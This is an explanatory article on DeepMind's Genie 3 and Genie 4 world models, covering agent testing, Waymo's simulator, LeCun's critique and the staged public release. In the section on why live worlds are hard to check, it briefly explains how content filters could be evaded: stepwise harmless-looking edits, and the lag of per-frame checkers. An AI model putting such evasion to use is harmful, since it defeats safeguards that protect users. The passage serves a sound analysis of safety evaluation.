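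Simulation errors become a bigger problem as agents improve. Suppose an agent makes a real mistake in 1% of 1,000 test runs, and the simulator causes a false failure in 10% of them. The tests would produce about 10 real failures and 100 false ones, so fewer than one in ten reported failures would be real. If the agent made mistakes in half its runs, most reported failures would be real.

Generated worlds are therefore better for finding possible weaknesses than for proving them. A tester can repeat a failed scene with small changes, check whether the events before the failure were physically plausible, and then recreate the case in a conventional simulator or on a test track. If the agent fails there too, that is good evidence of a real weakness.

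### Waymo's driving simulator

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has put Genie 3 to the most practical use so far. On 6 February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator built on Genie 3. Driving simulators usually learn only from recordings of driving. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so Waymo could use it to generate situations its cars had never recorded, including a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road.

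Waymo trained the model further to produce the sensor data its cars use, including camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can control how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road and its traffic, or type instructions to change the weather and time of day. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

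One use is to replay a real drive with a different decision. When a Waymo car gave way to another vehicle, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the car had driven on. A scene reconstructed from the original recording, for example with Gaussian splatting, breaks down when the new route shows things the cameras did not capture. Waymo's model can fill in the missing views. But it also has to predict how the other driver would have reacted, and DeepMind listed interactions between independent agents among Genie 3's weaknesses.

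Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the worlds as training material for rare cases, while Waymo's announcement also presents them as a more rigorous safety test. The AI news site The Decoder noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo can compare simulations of ordinary traffic with its recordings from nearly 200 million miles of autonomous driving. It has far less data to compare with a simulated tornado, so the simulator's accuracy is hardest to check for the rare cases where it is most useful.

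Even so, Waymo's use of Genie 3 is good evidence that a general world model can be a valuable starting point for a specialised simulator. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Waymo's agent only has to drive.

### Genie 4 and Gemini Robotics

DeepMind returned to robots with Genie 4, whose web page describes an experiment with Gemini Robotics, the company's AI models for robots. The language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as text captions while it generated the scene. DeepMind says this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

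The captions make this a very different test from SIMA's in 2025. Genie 3 received only the agent's movements and had to generate their consequences, whereas Genie 4 received a description of what was supposed to happen next. If a caption says that the robot arm lifts a tube, a video of the arm lifting it shows that Genie 4 can follow the caption, but not that any particular motor commands would have lifted the tube. Such videos could help people inspect a plan or produce training examples, but DeepMind has not reported whether they made a robot more successful.

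### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, agrees that AI needs world models but thinks generating video is the wrong way to build them. His definition of a world model, which Brown University (2026) quotes, is much like DeepMind's but does not require the model to produce images.

His argument starts from the fact that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. In *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), he gives the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall if the person lets go, but not in which direction or what every pixel will look like. A network that has to predict all those details uses its capacity on them instead of on the more important fact that the pen will fall. In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) argues that generative prediction works for text but fails for images,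 video and sensor data, and that pixel predictions come out blurry. They are blurry because a network trained to minimise its average error will draw a mixture of all the directions in which the pen might fall.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It converts what it observes into an abstract representation and predicts how that representation will change, leaving out details that nobody could predict. LeCun and Manyika (2026) give a comparable example from fluid dynamics, where engineers sometimes need only an aircraft's lift and drag and can predict those without simulating the flow in detail. Genie 3, by contrast, generates about 22 million pixels for each second of play, while a robot crossing a room may need to know only where the furniture is and whether anything is moving. LeCun has a commercial interest in the dispute as executive chairman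 of AMI Labs, an AI startup, but he held this view before taking that role. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora* quotes him calling the generation of pixels for this purpose "wasteful and doomed to failure".

The closest DeepMind has come to a reply is from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who was speaking about video models in general. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he praised how well Veo 3 models intuitive physics and argued that such models capture "some of the real structure of the physical world". On this view, a network must learn a good deal about how things behave to generate convincing video.

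Both positions have some support. Genie 3's pictures are sharp, so blur is no longer the obstacle. A generative model can pick one plausible way for the pen to fall instead of averaging all of them. But Genie 3's broken domino sequences show that it can still get the consequences wrong in a sharp picture. That problem is closer to LeCun's deeper complaint.

How much LeCun's complaint weakens DeepMind's argument depends on what the world model is for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent planning its next move can ignore the pattern on the carpet, so LeCun's case is strong for planning. But a training environment for an agent that sees through a camera has to supply pictures, and any realistic fall of the pen will do. Agents can also practise without pictures. The survey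 *World Models* describes the Dreamer agents, which learned complex behaviour entirely inside compressed representations of their environments. Genie 3's advantage is that an agent like SIMA 2, which already works from a screen, can enter its worlds without modification.

### From skilled agents to AGI

TechRadar's October 2026 opinion piece *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* argues that convincing fake worlds do not show that AI understands the real one. This does not necessarily defeat DeepMind's argument, which depends on what agents learn in the worlds, not on whether Genie understands them. It is harder to say whether better embodied agents would bring AI closer to general intelligence.

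SIMA 2 offers a little evidence on this, and it is not encouraging. After training in games, its scores fell by 8% on a coding benchmark, 15% on a mathematics benchmark and 20% on a science benchmark, relative to the Gemini model it started from. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and networks often lose some old skills when they learn new ones. But learning to act did not make the model better at reasoning on these tests. The team did not report how later practice in Genie 3 affected these scores.

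A step towards AGI may still be useful if it gives agents one missing ability, and the low scores of the untrained Gemini models show that acting in 3D worlds was one. But at Davos in January 2026, five months after Genie 3's launch, Hassabis said that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

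## Why was access limited at first, and what happened as it widened?

DeepMind's teams could send agents into Genie 3's worlds from the start. Most other people waited almost six months to try the model, and the first public version was open only to paying subscribers in the United States.

### The research preview

In the August 2025 announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's "open-ended and real-time capabilities" brought new safety challenges, and that they had worked closely with DeepMind's Responsible Development & Innovation Team to address them. DeepMind would therefore begin with a limited research preview for "a small cohort of academics and creators". It wanted their feedback while it continued to study the risks and possible ways to reduce them.

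Parker-Holder and Fruchter did not name a specific harm, a test or a threshold for wider release. They said only that they were exploring how to admit more testers, and TechTalks reported that DeepMind had given no timeline for a general release. The announcement also does not mention a model card, the document in which AI companies usually describe a model's testing and known risks. It does not mention an assessment under the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, either. DeepMind may still have produced one or both.

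Besides safety, cost may have been a reason to keep the preview small. Genie 3 needs powerful chips for as long as someone is playing, so opening it to everyone would have been expensive. Google DeepMind did not discuss cost in its announcement.

### Why a live world is harder to check

DeepMind did not explain why the two features it named create new risks, but a likely reason is that they weaken the usual ways of screening AI-generated video. Software can check every frame of a finished clip before anyone sees it, and if that takes a few seconds, the user waits slightly longer.

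Genie 3 generates its world live, so if a checker needs half a second to recognise a forbidden image, the user will have seen 12 frames before the checker can stop the session. Google could hold every frame back for half a second, but then the world would respond half a second late to every key press.

A company can also screen the prompt, but in an open-ended world the prompt describes only a small part of what will appear. Someone who asks for an abandoned hospital doesn't specify what is behind each door, and the model generates the rooms as the user reaches them. If the user makes ten choices with five options each, a single prompt can lead to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different routes, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

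Promptable world events make screening harder still. A user could type a series of changes that each look harmless but add up to a scene that would have been blocked if requested in one prompt. A filter would have to evaluate each request together with what is already on the screen.

### Project Genie opens to subscribers

Google opened the model to the public on 29 January 2026 through the Project Genie app, an "experimental research prototype" (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Users had to be at least 18, live in the United States and subscribe to Google AI Ultra. Business accounts were excluded. AI Ultra started at $100 a month in November 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

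To make a world, the user describes a place and a character, then chooses how to move and a first-person or third-person view. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro draws a preview, which the user can edit before entering. Users can also start from an uploaded picture, rework existing worlds and download videos of their explorations. heise online's *Project Genie* considered game prototyping an obvious use, but the August 2025 article *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* had reported that many people in the games industry doubted such tools would help.

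The app left out some features DeepMind had announced in August, including promptable world events. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out ‘Project Genie’ to generate playable worlds* reported that Google was working to add these events. The app also limited each session to 60 seconds, although Genie 3 itself could run for a few minutes.

Both restrictions probably made the app easier to supervise. A short session leaves less time for something harmful to appear, and without events a user cannot type new requests after entering the world. But Rivas and colleagues did not present either restriction as a safety measure. Under the heading "How we're building responsibly", they listed the 60-second limit alongside unrealistic worlds and characters that respond slowly. They did not mention any content filter, safety test or watermark.

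Google DeepMind's later product page for Genie 3 repeats most of the August statement on responsibility. It leaves out the passage about the small cohort and the feedback DeepMind hoped to gather, and it does not report what the testers found.

Diego Rivas, a product manager at DeepMind, told heise online that users kept entering prompts such as "take me to New York" and "show me my hometown". Google responded by letting them start from real places in Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, beginning with locations in the United States.

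The download feature may create a new risk, because a video of a flood in a recognisable street could pass for news footage even if Genie 3 got some of the buildings wrong.

### Genie 4 and a faster release

DeepMind gave Genie 4 to trusted testers on 27 October 2026. Rivas and Kumar announced its release to eligible Ultra subscribers on 18 November, 22 days later. Genie 3 had reached the same group 177 days after its announcement. On 19 November, gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026) reported that developers could also build the model into their own software. Subscribers to Google AI Pro, another paid plan, could join a waiting list, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026).

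Genie 4 generates sound along with its pictures, including background noise and characters' speech. Google says its physics and human movement are also more realistic. Users can type changes while a world is running, as in the original demonstrations of Genie 3. According to Gangwar, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash now helps with complicated requests by breaking them into smaller steps, tracking the scene as it develops and revising the steps if the user asks for something else.

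The same arrangement could in principle let Gemini detect harmful scenes, but DeepMind's Genie 4 page mentions only that Gemini interprets prompts, plans events and keeps the simulation coherent.

Sources disagree about how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Gangwar and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) both said the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) put the maximum length of an experience at roughly two minutes, while DeepMind's page lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction.

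A scene cannot stay consistent for two minutes in a one-minute session. The press reports may describe what the model can do, while DeepMind's page may describe what users can expect. The page is the better guide for users because it comes from the developer and lists the November release, while the press reports date from October.

Genie 3 remained available in Project Genie and improved at the same time. Its sessions grew from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). AlternativeTo also lists real-time events, links between worlds and starting points taken from panoramic images. Subscribers got real-time events and longer sessions nearly ten months after the app opened, and those sessions are longer than the ones DeepMind's page describes for Genie 4.

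### The two responsibility statements

DeepMind described its precautions in more detail for Genie 4 than it had for Genie 3:

| Subject | Genie 3, August 2025 | Genie 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is new | Open-ended and real-time capabilities | Real-time generation combined with photorealism |
| Aim | Support human creativity and limit "unintended impacts" | Prevent "harmful or malicious content" |
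| Work before release | Worked with the Responsible Development & Innovation Team | Carried out internal safety evaluations |
| Limits on content | None named | "Strict safety guardrails", consistent with policies for other models |
| First users | A small cohort of academics and creators | Trusted tester partners |
| Purpose of early access | Gather feedback and study risks and mitigations | Gather early feedback before a broader release |
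| Labelling | None named | SynthID watermarks on all video and audio |
| Threshold for wider release | None named | None named |

The later statement is a clear improvement because DeepMind names actual measures. But the company does not say which harms it tested for, how often the model produced forbidden content or how the guardrails work during a live session. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the evaluations were as "rigorous" as DeepMind says.

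SynthID, the most specific of the measures, is a digital watermark that people cannot see or hear but that can help identify a recording as AI-generated. overfeed.news reports that it covers all video and audio made in Project Genie, which would include worlds that run on Genie 3. If someone shared the invented flood as news, a journalist could check the recording for the watermark. SynthID does not stop anyone from making the video, and a viewer who never checks for the watermark will not notice it.

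The 2025 statement was more candid about safety uncertainty. DeepMind said then that it was still working out what the risks were and how to deal with them. The Genie 4 page calls the model "an early, evolving technology", but its responsibility statement lists no open safety questions.

### Can outsiders judge a staged release?

The main argument for releasing a model in stages is that a company can find and fix problems while few people are exposed to them. Suppose one session in 10,000 produces something seriously harmful. A preview of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of encountering the problem, while a million public sessions would produce about 100 cases. An intermediate stage of 50,000 sessions would produce about five cases, which would probably be enough to reveal the problem. A small preview is therefore useful for finding common problems but cannot rule out rare ones.

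Staged release works this way only if the company looks for problems at each stage and is willing to delay the next one. Outsiders can see when DeepMind admitted each group, but not what it had learned by then. A company that was short of chips or wanted to reward its best customers might have released Genie 3 in much the same order. The age limit is obviously meant to be protective, but being able to pay $100 a month does not make someone a safer user.

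The faster release of Genie 4 is equally hard to interpret. DeepMind may have needed less time because it had already watched people use Genie 3 for nine months and could reuse safeguards from its other models. Or it may have spent too little time on a model that is more realistic than Genie 3 and can produce speech. The dates fit both explanations, and DeepMind has not published the test results that could help decide between them.

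Wider access makes independent checks easier. The team that compared Genie 3 with Unity's physics simulator used Project Genie, and safety researchers could also use the app to try a fixed set of forbidden requests and count how many get through. Developer access could let them automate much of that work. They could measure how well the current safeguards work, but they couldn't learn from these tests what DeepMind knew when it decided to release the model.

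Only DeepMind can provide that information. It could publish the types of harm it tested for, the failure rate for each, and the results that would have delayed a release. It has a good reason to withhold detailed examples of successful attacks, since they might help people get around the safeguards. Overall failure rates would help attackers much less and would still let outsiders judge whether the model was ready.
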